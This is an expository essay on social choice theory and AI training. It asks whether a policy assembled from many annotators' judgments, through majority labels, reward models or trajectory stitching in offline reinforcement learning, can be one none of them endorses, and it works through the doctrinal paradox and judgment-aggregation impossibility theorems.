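# Whether a Policy Combined from Many Annotators' Judgments Can Be One That None of Them Endorses

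## How feedback from many people becomes one policy

Developers often train AI systems on feedback from many people. Some show a robot how to fold a sweater, some pick the better of two chatbot answers, and some vote on rules for the chatbot to follow. Training turns all of this into one policy, a single way of behaving. Because the people disagree about some things and each supplies only a small part of the feedback, the policy may be one that none of them would have chosen. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, ask whether feedback from diverse people will conflict and make a system behave inconsistently. Social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, has long dealt with this worry. Grandi (2014), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, recounts what the Marquis de Condorcet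 noticed in 1785. Even when three people each rank options A, B and C consistently, a majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A.

A *policy* is a rule that determines what an AI system does in each situation. For a robot, the situation is whatever its cameras and joints register, and the action is a movement. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far, and the action is a reply. The rule may involve chance. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model's policy as a function that gives, for each prompt, a probability distribution over responses. A *trajectory* is a complete sequence of situations and actions, such as one folding of a sweater or one chat with a customer. People contribute trajectories, or opinions about parts of them, but the trained policy also covers situations that none of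 those people saw.

An *annotator*, or contributor, is a person whose demonstrations, ratings or comparisons a developer uses in training. A *reward model* is a function, learned from human comparisons, that scores any piece of behaviour. The developer then trains the policy to score well.

In reinforcement learning, a system ordinarily acts, receives a reward (a number that measures how well things went) and adjusts its behaviour. *Offline reinforcement learning* uses a fixed record of past behaviour instead, which is attractive in medicine or driving, where experiments are dangerous. *Learning from the Test* (2026) formally defines this record as a list of steps (s, a, r, s′), each containing a situation, the action taken, the reward and the next situation. The system must use only this list to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.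 The steps may come from one earlier policy or several, but they don't include who took each action.

### Three ways to assemble a policy

One way is to join pieces of demonstrated behaviour. Ren, Hou and Song (2026), in *NEEDLEWORK*, give the example of a two-armed robot that folds laundry. One demonstration folds the sleeves reliably but needs several corrective grasps for the bottom fold, while another makes a mess of the sleeves and folds the bottom cleanly. A robot that took the sleeves from the first and the bottom from the second would do better than either. The usual word for this is *stitching*, which Baek, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, define as combining segments of different trajectories into new ones that the dataset did not explicitly contain. (Some methods construct the joins outright; in others they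 fall out of estimating how much reward each situation leads to.)

The gains can be large. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) uses offline reinforcement learning to train a scheduling policy on randomly generated schedules. The best of the random schedules had an average gap of 28.16% to the reference solution, while a single attempt by the learned policy had a gap of 10.68%. The paper treats this as consistent with stitching, in which the policy can begin as one recorded schedule did and continue as another did, producing a schedule that does not appear in the data.

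In the laundry work, Ren and colleagues keep a join between two successful demonstrations only if it shortens the remaining path to completion. Nobody asks the demonstrators whether they like the combination. With sweaters they presumably would, but it is less obvious that two customer-service workers would like a combination of their approaches if one apologises at length and then refuses, while the other is curt and then generous.

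Pooling several people's demonstrations can also make a policy worse even when everyone wants the same thing. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, trained a simulated robot arm to put a square nut on a rod by copying recordings of two experienced and two inexperienced human operators. A half-and-half dataset needed 13% more demonstrations than predicted from the separate values of the two groups' data. With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, policies trained on the mixture succeeded in 47% of attempts, less than policies trained on only the experienced operators' data (57%) or only the inexperienced operators' data (52%). The inexperienced operators' recordings were longer and so took up more of the training, but the disadvantage of mixing remained when Guo and colleagues drew every demonstration equally often. Success rates don't measure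 approval, but these results make it hard to assume that a blend of two people's behaviour will fall somewhere between the two.

A developer can instead fit one reward to everybody's comparisons. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the dominant way of shaping a language model after its initial training on text. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps:

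1. Annotators rank possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. Where several annotators ranked the same output, the developer aggregates their judgments, for instance by majority.
3. The developer uses the rankings to create a reward model that can score any output.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

Disagreement can disappear at step 2, where a majority label replaces the individual ones. It can also disappear at step 3, where, as Halpern and colleagues point out, the usual methods treat conflicting preferences as noisy readings of a single truth. Either way, the policy is optimized for a single score.

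The published data often make it hard to determine what any one contributor would have thought. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares groups of annotators, describes several of the standard datasets. HelpSteer2 contains aggregated scores for separate attributes of each response, with no record of who gave them. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item. MultiPref is more useful here because each of its 10,461 comparisons has two judgments from crowdworkers and two from screened experts.

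The remaining way is to vote on each criterion or rule separately. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, did this with 1,002 American adults, who proposed statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. Software sorted the voters into two opinion groups, and each statement's score was the product of the estimated rates of agreement in the two groups. A statement with 90% support in one group and 50% in the other would score 0.45. The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. It then merged similar statements and trained a model on the resulting "constitution". The scoring rule protects a minority from statements it dislikes, but each statement is scored regardless of which others make the list. Participants cast 34 votes each on average, and 275 statements survived moderation,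 so a typical participant judged at most about an eighth of them.

Votes of this kind are also used in evaluation. For *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, three experts voted on each grading criterion separately, and a criterion was kept if at least two of them voted for it.

In practice, developers combine these methods. The constitution in Huang and colleagues' work came from separate votes, but a model trained on a constitution typically learns through a reward model too, with an AI system comparing responses against the written principles. A *composite policy* is one whose parts come from different contributors or from separate votes, whichever method produced it.

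### A refund, a replacement and store credit

Suppose a company is training a customer-service agent to handle complaints about broken goods. The agent may grant any combination of a refund, a replacement and store credit. Three annotators each say what it should do.

| Annotator | Refund | Replacement | Store credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | yes | yes | no |
| B | yes | no | yes |
| C | no | yes | yes |

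All three annotators also think that granting every remedy is too much, and none of them votes to do so. But each remedy gets two votes out of three, so if the company decides on the remedies one at a time by majority, the agent grants them all.

Nobody made a mistake here, and nobody was inconsistent. de Haan (2018), in *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation*, uses exactly this pattern of ballots, with abstract yes-or-no issues in place of the remedies, to show that majority rule can break a constraint which every voter satisfies. (The doctrinal paradox, in which a court's majority views on the parts of a case contradict its majority verdict, is a close relative.)

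Part of the problem is that the ballots don't record how the remedies depend on one another. A rejects store credit when the customer already has a refund and a replacement, but might well accept it if the warehouse had run out of replacements. Preferences are *separable* when what a person wants on one part does not depend on what happens on the others. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes* (Xia, Conitzer and Lang, 2011) gives an everyday example of preferences that are not separable. Some residents would like a tennis court but, because of the budget, do not want one if a swimming pool is also built. They cannot express that in a separate vote on the tennis court.

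### Four things that "nobody endorses it" can mean

In some sense, none of A, B and C supports the agent that grants everything. But "support" can be defined in at least four ways, and the definitions give different results even in this small case.

The weakest version is that the policy is *no contributor's first choice*. This is true of the agent, since no ballot has three yeses. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) describes referendums on three propositions in which the winning combination, out of eight possible, is the one that the fewest voters chose. But this should be expected for a policy of any size, because twenty yes-or-no choices already allow 1,048,576 different policies, and a thousand annotators can have at most a thousand first choices between them. The robot that folds both the sleeves and the bottom well does something that neither demonstration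 did, and probably nobody would object.

It is more serious if *no contributor finds the policy acceptable*. Establishing this requires knowing what each person would accept, which a ballot of first choices doesn't show. Rankings provide more information. Xia and colleagues report that when people vote issue by issue, the winner can be a combination that every voter ranks very low. But a low rank is not a rejection, since a person may rank eight hotels and still be content with the eighth. Whether the generous agent is unacceptable depends on whether the annotators use "too much" to mean a firing offence or something slightly wasteful.

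Or it may be that *every contributor prefers some other available policy*. If each contributor can have a different policy in mind, this usually means only that the combined policy is nobody's first choice. The claim is more interesting if everyone prefers the same alternative. The combined policy is then *Pareto-dominated*, a term that also applies when the alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody. An alternative counts against the combined policy only if the company could have built it.

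The ballots in the table do not show whether the generous agent is dominated. Suppose that A, B and C each count the remedies on which the agent departs from their own ballot. Granting everything departs from each ballot once. Granting only the refund and the replacement matches A's ballot but departs from B's twice and from C's twice. No package gets closer to one ballot without moving further from another, so the generous agent is not dominated. But if all three regard overcompensation as the worst possible outcome, every other package dominates granting everything, including a flat refusal.

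Finally, the policy may *break a constraint that every contributor respects*. Grandi uses this as the general definition of a paradox: a way of combining ballots, a set of ballots and a constraint, where every ballot satisfies the constraint but the combined outcome does not. In the running example, the constraint is "not all three". One can check for this without knowing anyone's full ranking, but the constraint has to be one that people actually hold. Whenever the outcome matches nobody's ballot, every ballot satisfies the constraint "anything but that outcome", so if constraints made up to fit the outcome counted, this sense would be the same as the first-choice one. All three ballots in the table also happen to grant exactly two remedies, though no annotator said that two was the right number.

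Suppose each person finds their own favourite policy acceptable, and that favourite obeys the constraints they hold. Then a policy that fails in any of the three stronger senses is also nobody's first choice, but a policy that is nobody's first choice need not fail in any of them. A policy can also break a shared constraint even when there is no alternative that everyone could agree is better, as the counting example shows.

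Whether a combined policy can be one that none of its contributors endorses depends on what "endorses" means. That the policy can be nobody's first choice follows almost from arithmetic. Whether it can break a constraint that all the contributors respect depends on how the separate questions are logically related, and logic alone can often settle this. Whether they would all find it unacceptable, or all prefer the same alternative, depends on what they think of whole policies, and developers seldom ask them. OpenAI acknowledges this with unusual frankness in *Collective alignment* (2025). It had about a thousand people rank responses to prompts and used the results to propose changes to the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. OpenAI lists among the limitations that participants judged differences in behaviour "in isolation", without weighing one principle against another,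 and that it did not validate the final proposals with them.

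## Proofs about combining judgments on linked questions

The modern study of how a group can break a constraint that all its members respect began with work on courts. In *Unpacking the Court*, the legal theorists Kornhauser and Sager (1986) argued that a court will act consistently from case to case if each of its judges does. They found no such guarantee for coherence, which also depends on whether the judges agree on what coherence requires.

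The standard example is a breach-of-contract case before three judges. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| Judge | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge applies the law correctly, but the majority judgments in the bottom row violate it. The defendant goes free if the judges vote on the verdict, but pays if they vote on the two issues and then apply the law. According to List's *The theory of judgment aggregation* (2009), Kornhauser named this the *doctrinal paradox* in 1992. A year later, Kornhauser and Sager argued that neither way of counting is always better, and that a court facing the paradox should choose between them deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief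 Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces similar problems to Poisson in 1837 and to the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921.

The same problem can arise with annotators. Suppose a guideline requires a chatbot to refuse a request if and only if the request is illegal and an answer would be of real help. Three annotators fill in the columns "illegal", "would help" and "refuse" in the same pattern as the judges. If the developer keeps the majority label in each column, the combined labels are "yes" for "illegal" and "would help" but "no" for "refuse". No annotator chose that combination, and it violates the guideline.

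The philosopher Philip Pettit widened the problem in 2001 and called it the *discursive dilemma*. He applied it to any group that has to give reasons for its decisions, and moved the emphasis from the conflict between two ways of counting to the contradiction among the statements the group accepts (Mongin 2018, *Judgment Aggregation*). The court accepts that there was a contract, that there was a breach, that the defendant is not liable, and, unanimously, that the defendant is liable if and only if there was both a contract and a breach. List and Puppe (2007), in *Judgment aggregation*, point out that the court could vote on any three of these matters and deduce the fourth, and that the result depends on which three it picks. If it votes on contract, breach and liability, it has to reject the legal rule that all three judges accept.

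*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) gives a variant that bears more directly on endorsement. Three employees who own their company must decide whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will support the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these premises, so every premise passes by two votes to one, but all three employees oppose the sacrifice. If the company votes on the premises and derives its decision from the results, its judgments are consistent, but it makes a sacrifice that nobody wants. The votes on the premises have the same pattern as the ballots on the refund, the replacement and the store credit.

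### When majority voting is safe

The *agenda* is the set of linked yes-or-no questions that a group must answer. Formally, it contains each statement and its negation. A person's *judgment set* is the set of statements on the agenda that the person accepts. It is complete if it answers every question, and consistent if all the answers can be true together, along with any rule that everyone takes for granted (such as the law of contract, or "not all three remedies").

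A set of answers is *minimally inconsistent* if the answers cannot all hold together, but removing any one of them makes the rest consistent. In the court example, "valid contract, breach, not liable" is such a set. In the customer-service example, the set is yes to the refund, yes to the replacement and yes to the store credit.

With an odd number of voters, majority voting is guaranteed to give a consistent result exactly when every minimally inconsistent set has at most two members. List and Puppe credit this test to Nehring and Puppe and to Dietrich and List, and Grandi proves a version of it for constraints written as logical formulas. To see why a two-member set cannot make the result inconsistent, suppose the shared rule forbids granting both a refund and a replacement. If a majority votes for the refund and a majority votes for the replacement, at least one voter must have voted for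 both, because the two majorities together have more members than there are voters. That voter broke the rule, contrary to the assumption that every voter respects it.

Three majorities, by contrast, need not have any member in common. If a third of the voters reject only the first answer in a minimally inconsistent set of three, another third reject only the second, and the rest reject only the third, then each voter is consistent. But each answer has about two-thirds support, so the majority accepts all three. The customer-service example fails the test in this way, because its minimally inconsistent set has three members and A, B and C each reject a different one.

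Whether majority votes are guaranteed to be consistent depends on the form of the rules, not the number of questions. The rule "at most one remedy" preserves the guarantee however many remedies there are, because it only forbids pairs. "Exactly one remedy" can fail when there are three. If A wants only a refund, B only a replacement and C only store credit, each remedy loses by two votes to one and the customer gets nothing, which breaks the rule. A long guideline made up of rules like "if the reply gives a dose, it must name a source" also preserves the guarantee, since each rule forbids one pair of answers, but a single rule of the form "if X and Y, then Z" is enough to lose it. Separate votes on criteria with no links between them can't contradict one another.

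### Conditions on a rule for combining judgments

Another rule might succeed where majority voting fails. Finding out requires specifying what a rule should do, and researchers have settled on a few conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | In annotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal domain | The rule works for every combination of complete and consistent judgment sets. | The developer can process any coherent forms, however much the annotators disagree. |
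| Collective rationality | The group's judgment set is always complete and consistent. | The merged record answers every question and obeys the shared guideline. |
| Independence | If the same people accept a statement in two situations, the group accepts it in both or in neither. | The developer tallies each label or criterion on its own. |
| Systematicity | Independence holds, and the same pattern of support has the same effect for every statement. | One threshold applies to all labels, and to "no" as much as to "yes". |
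| Anonymity | Exchanging judgment sets between people changes nothing. | No annotator's vote counts for more than another's. |
| Unanimity preservation | If everyone submits the same judgment set, the group adopts it. | If all the forms are identical, the merged record matches them. |

Majority voting with an odd number of voters meets all of these conditions except collective rationality, which it fails on agendas like the court's. The medical experts who chose the grading criteria for MedDialogRubrics used a rule of this kind.

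Independence is the most disputed condition because it ignores the links between questions that cause the problem in the first place, but there are practical reasons to want it. Mongin notes that without it, whoever writes the agenda may be able to change the group's answer to one question by adding or removing others. In annotation, this means adding a column to the form could flip the label in an existing column. List and Puppe add that if a rule satisfies independence and extra support for a statement never counts against that statement, nobody can bring the group's answer to a question closer to their own view by misreporting their judgments, and that no other rule has this property.

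### The theorem of List and Pettit

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity while always producing a complete and consistent result that includes whatever follows from it. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people and any agenda that contains two basic statements P and Q, the compound statement "P and Q", and the negations of these. ("P or Q" or "if P then Q" would do in place of "P and Q".)

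To see why, suppose three people vote as the judges did, with "liable" standing for "P and Q". P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters. By anonymity it doesn't matter who the supporters are, and by systematicity it doesn't matter which statement they support. Only the number of supporters counts, so the group must accept all three statements or none. Accepting all three is contradictory. If the group accepts none, then by completeness it must accept "not P", "not Q" and "P and Q", which is also contradictory.

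For a larger odd group, we add people in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three statements, so the same argument applies. For an even group, we suppose that half the people accept "P and Q" and the other half reject it. The statement and its negation then have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither. The even case is less interesting because it relies only on ties. Nehring and Puppe (2007) observe in *Consistent Judgement Aggregation* that an even group has no anonymous and systematic rule even for a single question.

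The customer-service agenda doesn't contain a statement of the form "P and Q", but a similar argument works for three annotators. A rule that treats all annotators and all answers alike must let two votes beat one, or let one vote beat two. If two beat one, the ballots of A, B and C lead the agent to grant all three remedies. If one beats two, the agent grants all three when each annotator wants only one remedy and each wants a different one, because every remedy then has one vote for it and two against.

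Dropping anonymity helps very little. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (journal version 2007), prove two theorems without it. The first keeps systematicity and covers every agenda that has a minimally inconsistent set of at least three members and a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when one reverses an even number of its answers. (These can be the same set.) On such an agenda, a systematic rule that satisfies universal domain and collective rationality must either always copy one fixed person's judgments or always adopt the exact opposite of them. The customer-service agenda qualifies, because reversing two of the three yeses leaves a single remedy, which is allowed. There, the rule must copy one annotator, because if it adopted the opposite of that annotator's judgments, a ballot to grant nothing would make the agent grant everything,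 which is not allowed.

### Dropping systematicity

Systematicity is a demanding condition, as List and Pettit acknowledge. A developer who marks a reply as harmful whenever any annotator objects violates it, because one vote for "harmful" then outweighs two for "harmless".

On the agenda {p, q, p and q}, a simple rule satisfies both independence and unanimity preservation. The group says yes to whatever everyone accepts and no to everything else. Its judgments are always consistent, because it says yes to "p and q" exactly when everyone accepts both p and q, which is exactly when it says yes to each of them. The rule decides each question separately and gives everyone the same say. It fails only systematicity, because a single person can bring about a no but not a yes.

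Nehring and Puppe assume that the group can reach every consistent result and that extra support for a statement never counts against it. They show that, under these assumptions, every rule that tallies the questions of this agenda separately lets every member of some fixed set of people veto any yes. The set may contain everyone, or only one person, who is then a dictator.

The unanimity rule is also available to the company in the running example. None of the remedies has the support of all three annotators, so the agent would refuse everything. This respects "not all three". (With more annotators the company could be less strict, since any threshold above two-thirds for each remedy is enough.)

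### When only a dictator remains

The second theorem of Dietrich and List replaces systematicity with independence and unanimity, but it requires a more tightly linked agenda. One statement *conditionally entails* another if it implies the other when combined with further agenda statements that are compatible with the first statement and also with the denial of the second. An agenda is *path-connected* if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every statement to every other. Suppose an agenda is path-connected and has a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when one reverses an even number of its answers. Then the only rules that satisfy universal domain, collective rationality, independence and unanimity are dictatorships, which always copy the same person's judgments.

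The agenda {p, q, p and q} is not path-connected. A yes to p, together with a no to "p and q", implies a no to q, but no chain of such implications leads from a no back to a yes. The same is true of the customer-service agenda.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy can mislead on this point. It gives {p, q, p and q} and {p, q, if p then q}, with their negations, as examples of agendas on which Dietrich and List's conditions leave only dictatorships. But Dietrich and List state that their opening example, which has the form {p, q, if p then q}, is not path-connected, so their second theorem does not cover it. The unanimity rule is a counterexample to the claim about {p, q, p and q}.

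The customer-service agenda becomes path-connected if the annotators also agree that every customer with a broken product should get at least one remedy. All three ballots already satisfy this constraint. The agent must now grant one or two of the three remedies. (List and Puppe report the same structure in the problem of deciding who belongs to a social group, when the group can't be empty or include everyone.) The unanimity rule no longer works, because it grants no remedy on the ballots of A, B and C.

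Every other rule that tallies the remedies separately also fails, unless it is a dictatorship. The proof below applies List's general sketch to this agenda. A group of annotators is *winning* for an answer if the agent's policy adopts that answer whenever exactly those annotators give it. Independence makes this well defined, because whether the policy adopts an answer depends only on which annotators give it.

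1. A group that wins for one answer wins for all of them. Suppose group G wins for "refund". Let everyone vote for store credit, let G vote for the refund and against the replacement, and let everyone else do the reverse. Each ballot grants two remedies, which is allowed. The policy must grant store credit (by unanimity) and the refund (because G wins), so it must deny the replacement. Only G voted against the replacement, so G also wins for "no replacement". Now let everyone vote against the refund, let G vote against the replacement and for store credit, and let everyone else do the reverse. The policy denies the refund and the replacement, so it must grant store credit, and G wins for that too. Continuing in this way leads from "store credit" to "no refund", "replacement", "no store credit" and back to "refund".
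2. Given any group and the rest of the annotators, exactly one of the two wins. If the group votes for a refund and the rest vote against it, the policy has to side with one of them.
3. A winning group still wins after it gains members. Let G win, and let H contain G and some others. Everyone votes for store credit. In addition, G votes for the refund, and the annotators outside H vote for the replacement. The policy grants store credit and the refund, so it must deny the replacement. The people who voted against the replacement are exactly the members of H, so H wins.
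4. The overlap of two winning groups wins. Let G and H win. Annotators in both groups vote for the refund and the replacement, annotators in G but not H vote for the refund and store credit, and annotators outside G vote for the replacement and store credit. The refund has the votes of G. The replacement has the votes of everyone in H and perhaps some others, so it passes by step 3. The policy must therefore deny store credit, and only the overlap voted against it.
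5. One annotator decides everything. By step 4, the overlap of all the winning groups is itself a winning group. It can't be empty, because the whole body of annotators wins by unanimity, and so by step 2 a group of nobody loses. Pick someone in this overlap. Any group containing that person must win, since otherwise the remaining annotators would be a winning group without them. So the policy always matches that person's ballot.

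A dictatorship, which always adopts the same annotator's judgments, guarantees that at least one annotator endorses the whole policy. But a company that hired a thousand annotators presumably wanted the policy to reflect more than one person's judgments.

The following table collects what is possible on different agendas for an odd number of voters, at least three.

| Agenda | Is majority voting always consistent? | A non-dictatorial rule that tallies each question separately |
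| --- | --- | --- |
| At most one remedy | yes | majority voting |
| Not all three remedies | no | yes only with more than two-thirds support |
| {p, q, p and q} | no | yes only if everyone agrees |
| {p, q, p if and only if q} | no | yes if an odd number of people agree |
| One or two remedies out of three | no | none |
| The court's questions, with the law itself put to a vote | no | none |

All the rules in the last column also preserve unanimity. Nobody would want to use the odd-number rule, which List and Puppe report, because an extra yes can turn the group's yes into a no. But it is why Dietrich and List need their condition about reversing an even number of answers.

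The entry for the court comes from Mongin, who treats "liable if and only if contract and breach" as another statement the judges may accept or reject. Including this statement makes the agenda path-connected. The equivalent in annotation is asking people to vote on the guideline as well as the cases. This leaves fewer ways to combine their answers, although it sounds more democratic.

These results use "if" as in elementary logic, where rejecting "if p then q" commits a person to p being true and q false. But in everyday speech, an annotator can reject the rule "if the customer is rude, end the chat" without believing that the customer is rude. List and Puppe describe work by Dietrich on this everyday reading, which makes consistency easier to achieve. When the propositions are p, q and "if p then q", for example, a group can stay consistent while deciding q by simple majority, as long as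 it requires three-quarters support for p and for the rule.

### What carries over to training

The results so far concern yes-or-no judgments. List and Pettit's 2004 sequel, also titled *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, contrasts these with credences, which come in degrees. Training often uses degrees, which can remove the contradiction. If the company averages the ballots of A, B and C without rounding, each remedy gets a score of two-thirds and "all three remedies" gets a score of zero. These scores are coherent because they are the probabilities of a yes from an agent that follows a randomly chosen annotator's ballot. The contradiction returns if someone rounds each two-thirds up to a yes.

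The theorems apply most directly where developers turn disagreement into verdicts: majority labels, pass/fail criteria, and decisions about which principles to include in a constitution. They do not apply in the same way to a reward model trained on everyone's individual comparisons. Rankings are a special case of judgments, and Dietrich and List derive Arrow's theorem about combining rankings from their own theorem, but the cycles that can result from annotators' comparisons need separate treatment. The theorems also concern judgments that people make all at once, whereas a policy acts in sequence, and its earlier actions affect the situations it faces later.

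Real annotators are often inconsistent and leave questions blank. List and Pettit point out that this doesn't weaken their result, since a rule that can't always handle complete and consistent sets of judgments won't do better when it must also handle incomplete or inconsistent ones.

An impossibility theorem shows that every rule of a certain kind fails for some combination of judgments, but not how often contradictions occur. That combination might never come up. List and Pettit describe one kind of disagreement that is harmless for majority voting. Suppose an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side and those who say no are all on the other. Then the majority's answers are the same as those of the person in the middle, so the result is consistent and at least one person fully agrees with it. Annotators who differ only in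 how generous they are, and who would add the remedies in the same order, fit this pattern. A, B and C don't fit it, because each is the only one to reject some remedy and so would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

The proofs also don't address what people want. "Inconsistent" means that the combined answers break a rule of logic or a constraint that everyone respects, which is the last of the four senses of missing endorsement. In the contract case, a court cannot carry out an inconsistent set of judgments, so somebody has to notice the problem and give up one of the judgments. An AI agent that grants all three remedies will keep running, however, and the company may not notice the problem until it sees the bill.

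Conversely, a rule can pass every test of consistency and still produce a result that nobody wants. The employees who vote on premises end up with a pay cut that they all oppose. Under the unanimity rule, the customer-service agent refuses all three remedies, although each annotator wanted to grant two. This complies with the ban on granting all three, but it differs from every ballot on two remedies, while granting all three would differ on only one.

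## Proofs about joining actions into a sequence

Because a policy acts in sequence, stitching can join parts of different contributors' recordings into a new path. If all the contributors want the same thing, this path can be better by everyone's standard than anything they recorded. But the proof requires strong assumptions, and if those don't hold, every contributor may reject the result.

### How two recordings make a third path

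Suppose a company has recordings of two customer chats. Dana found the customer's order with one question but botched the return. Eli needed six questions to find the order but arranged the return smoothly. Halfway through, both chats reached the same state, with the order found and the return still to arrange. The company scores each half of both chats.

| Recording | Finding the order | Arranging the return | Total |
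| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dana | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Eli | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The usual method works backward from the end. It computes the *value* of each state, which is the most reward the policy can still collect from there.

1. From the shared state, the recordings contain two ways to continue, worth −1 and 3. The state therefore has a value of 3.
2. Dana's opening earns 2 and leads to a state worth 3, so it is worth 5. Eli's opening is worth 0 + 3 = 3.
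3. In each state, the policy takes the action with the highest figure. It opens like Dana and finishes like Eli, for a total of 5.

In symbols, V(s) is the largest value of r(s, a) + γV(s′) over the available actions a, where s′ is the next state. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The example ignores delay, so γ is 1. If the next state is uncertain, the method averages V(s′) over the possible next states.

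Hong, Dragan and Levine (2023) describe the same inference in *Offline RL with Observation Histories*: a path that ended badly may have started well, and the evidence is a different path that passed through the same state and ended well. Baek and colleagues call this implicit stitching because the method never writes out the joined path.

Hepburn and Montana (2022), in *Model-based Trajectory Stitching for Improved Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write out the joined sequence. Their program follows one recorded trajectory and, at each step, searches the other recordings for a next state that is at least as likely to follow and has a higher estimated value. If it finds one, it switches to that recording. The two recordings don't have to meet exactly, because a learned model supplies an action to connect them. The policy may therefore learn to do something at the join that none of the contributors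 did.

Some methods that learn from the same recordings do not stitch. Return-conditioned supervised learning trains a policy to imitate the actions that went with a given total reward. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) gives an example with three states in which no recording contains the best path, and the method can fail to find that path even with unlimited data. The method uses the total reward of each whole recording, which prevents it from combining information from different recordings.

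### The guarantee

Anyone who accepts the scores in the table should prefer the stitched chat to both recordings. This depends on the scores being *additive*, meaning that a chat is worth the sum of its steps, and *Markovian*, meaning that each reward depends only on the present state and action. Eli's ending is therefore worth 3 whoever found the order, and replacing Dana's ending with it must raise the total. If all the contributors share such a reward, and the company has estimated it correctly, they all have reason to welcome the stitched policy.

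If the contributors have different rewards, the company can maximise a weighted sum. Let J₁(π), J₂(π) and so on be the total rewards that the contributors expect from policy π, and give each contributor a positive weight w₁, w₂ and so on. If policy π* has the highest weighted sum, no available policy Pareto-dominates it, because a policy that was better for someone and worse for nobody would have a higher sum. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves this for any way of combining objectives in which improving one and leaving the others unchanged always improves the overall result. The weights must be positive because a policy can harm a contributor with a weight of zero without lowering the sum.

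This guarantee is useful because the ordinary method can find π* when all the contributors have additive, Markovian rewards, use the same discount factor and agree on how likely each action is to lead to each state. The weighted sum of their expected totals then equals the expected total of a single reward, w₁r₁(s, a) + w₂r₂(s, a) + …, which is also additive and Markovian. The company can therefore compute this weighted reward at each step and stitch as before.

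A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 also gives a reason to use a weighted sum rather than some other formula. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) relies on this theorem. Suppose that each contributor, and the group as a whole, ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every contributor is. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the contributors' utilities, plus a constant.

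The guarantee allows a policy that every annotator rejects. If one policy is worth 10 to Dana and 0 to Eli, another is worth 0 to Dana and 10 to Eli, and a third is worth 6 to each, then equal weights select the third. Neither of the others dominates it, but it is nobody's first choice, and if Dana and Eli both consider anything below 7 unacceptable, they both reject it.

The rewards must also be the contributors' own, and developers usually have to infer them from comparisons. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that developers commonly discard comparisons in which a person cannot choose, even though these can reveal a conflict between objectives such as speed and safety.

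### Steps whose effects depend on one another

In the running example, suppose that each annotator values every remedy they voted for at +1 and the one they voted against at −1.

| What the agent grants | A | B | C | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refund only | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Refund and replacement | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All three, if values simply add up | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
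| All three, with a shared penalty of 3 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −6 |

If the values simply add up, the generous agent is a reasonable compromise. It has the highest sum, no other package dominates it, and every annotator prefers it to an agent that grants nothing. But suppose all three annotators object to granting every remedy, and this lowers the agent's value to each of them by 3. Then they would all prefer any other package, including granting nothing, since no other package is worth less than −1 to any of them.

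Suppose each annotator handles one chat according to their own ballot, deciding first on the refund, then on the replacement and then on the store credit. Nobody grants all three, so the penalty never appears in the data. Suppose also that the state only indicates which remedy comes next, so all three chats pass through the same states. Summed over the annotators, granting a remedy earns 1 each time (two want it and one doesn't) and refusing it earns 0. The method therefore grants the refund and the replacement, as in A's chat, and then the store credit, as in B's or C's. It predicts a total of 3, but the penalty makes the true total −6.

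Now suppose the state lists the remedies the agent has already granted. When the store credit comes up, A has granted a refund and a replacement, B only a refund, and C only a replacement, so their chats are in three different states. Only A's state includes both other remedies, and the action recorded there is to refuse the credit. A's and B's chats still share a state after the refund, but joining them there reproduces either A's ballot or B's. Stitching can therefore no longer produce the path that grants all three remedies.

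The state needs to contain everything that affects the value of later steps. If it includes only the latest decision, A and C are in the same state when the store credit comes up, because both have just granted a replacement. A's opening can then be joined to C's ending, and the customer gets all three.

A complete state doesn't remove every risk, however. If the training data contain no example of an agent granting store credit after the other two remedies, a neural network may still assign it a value of +1 there because it was worth +1 elsewhere. The customer would then get the same package because of an extrapolation error rather than a stitching error.

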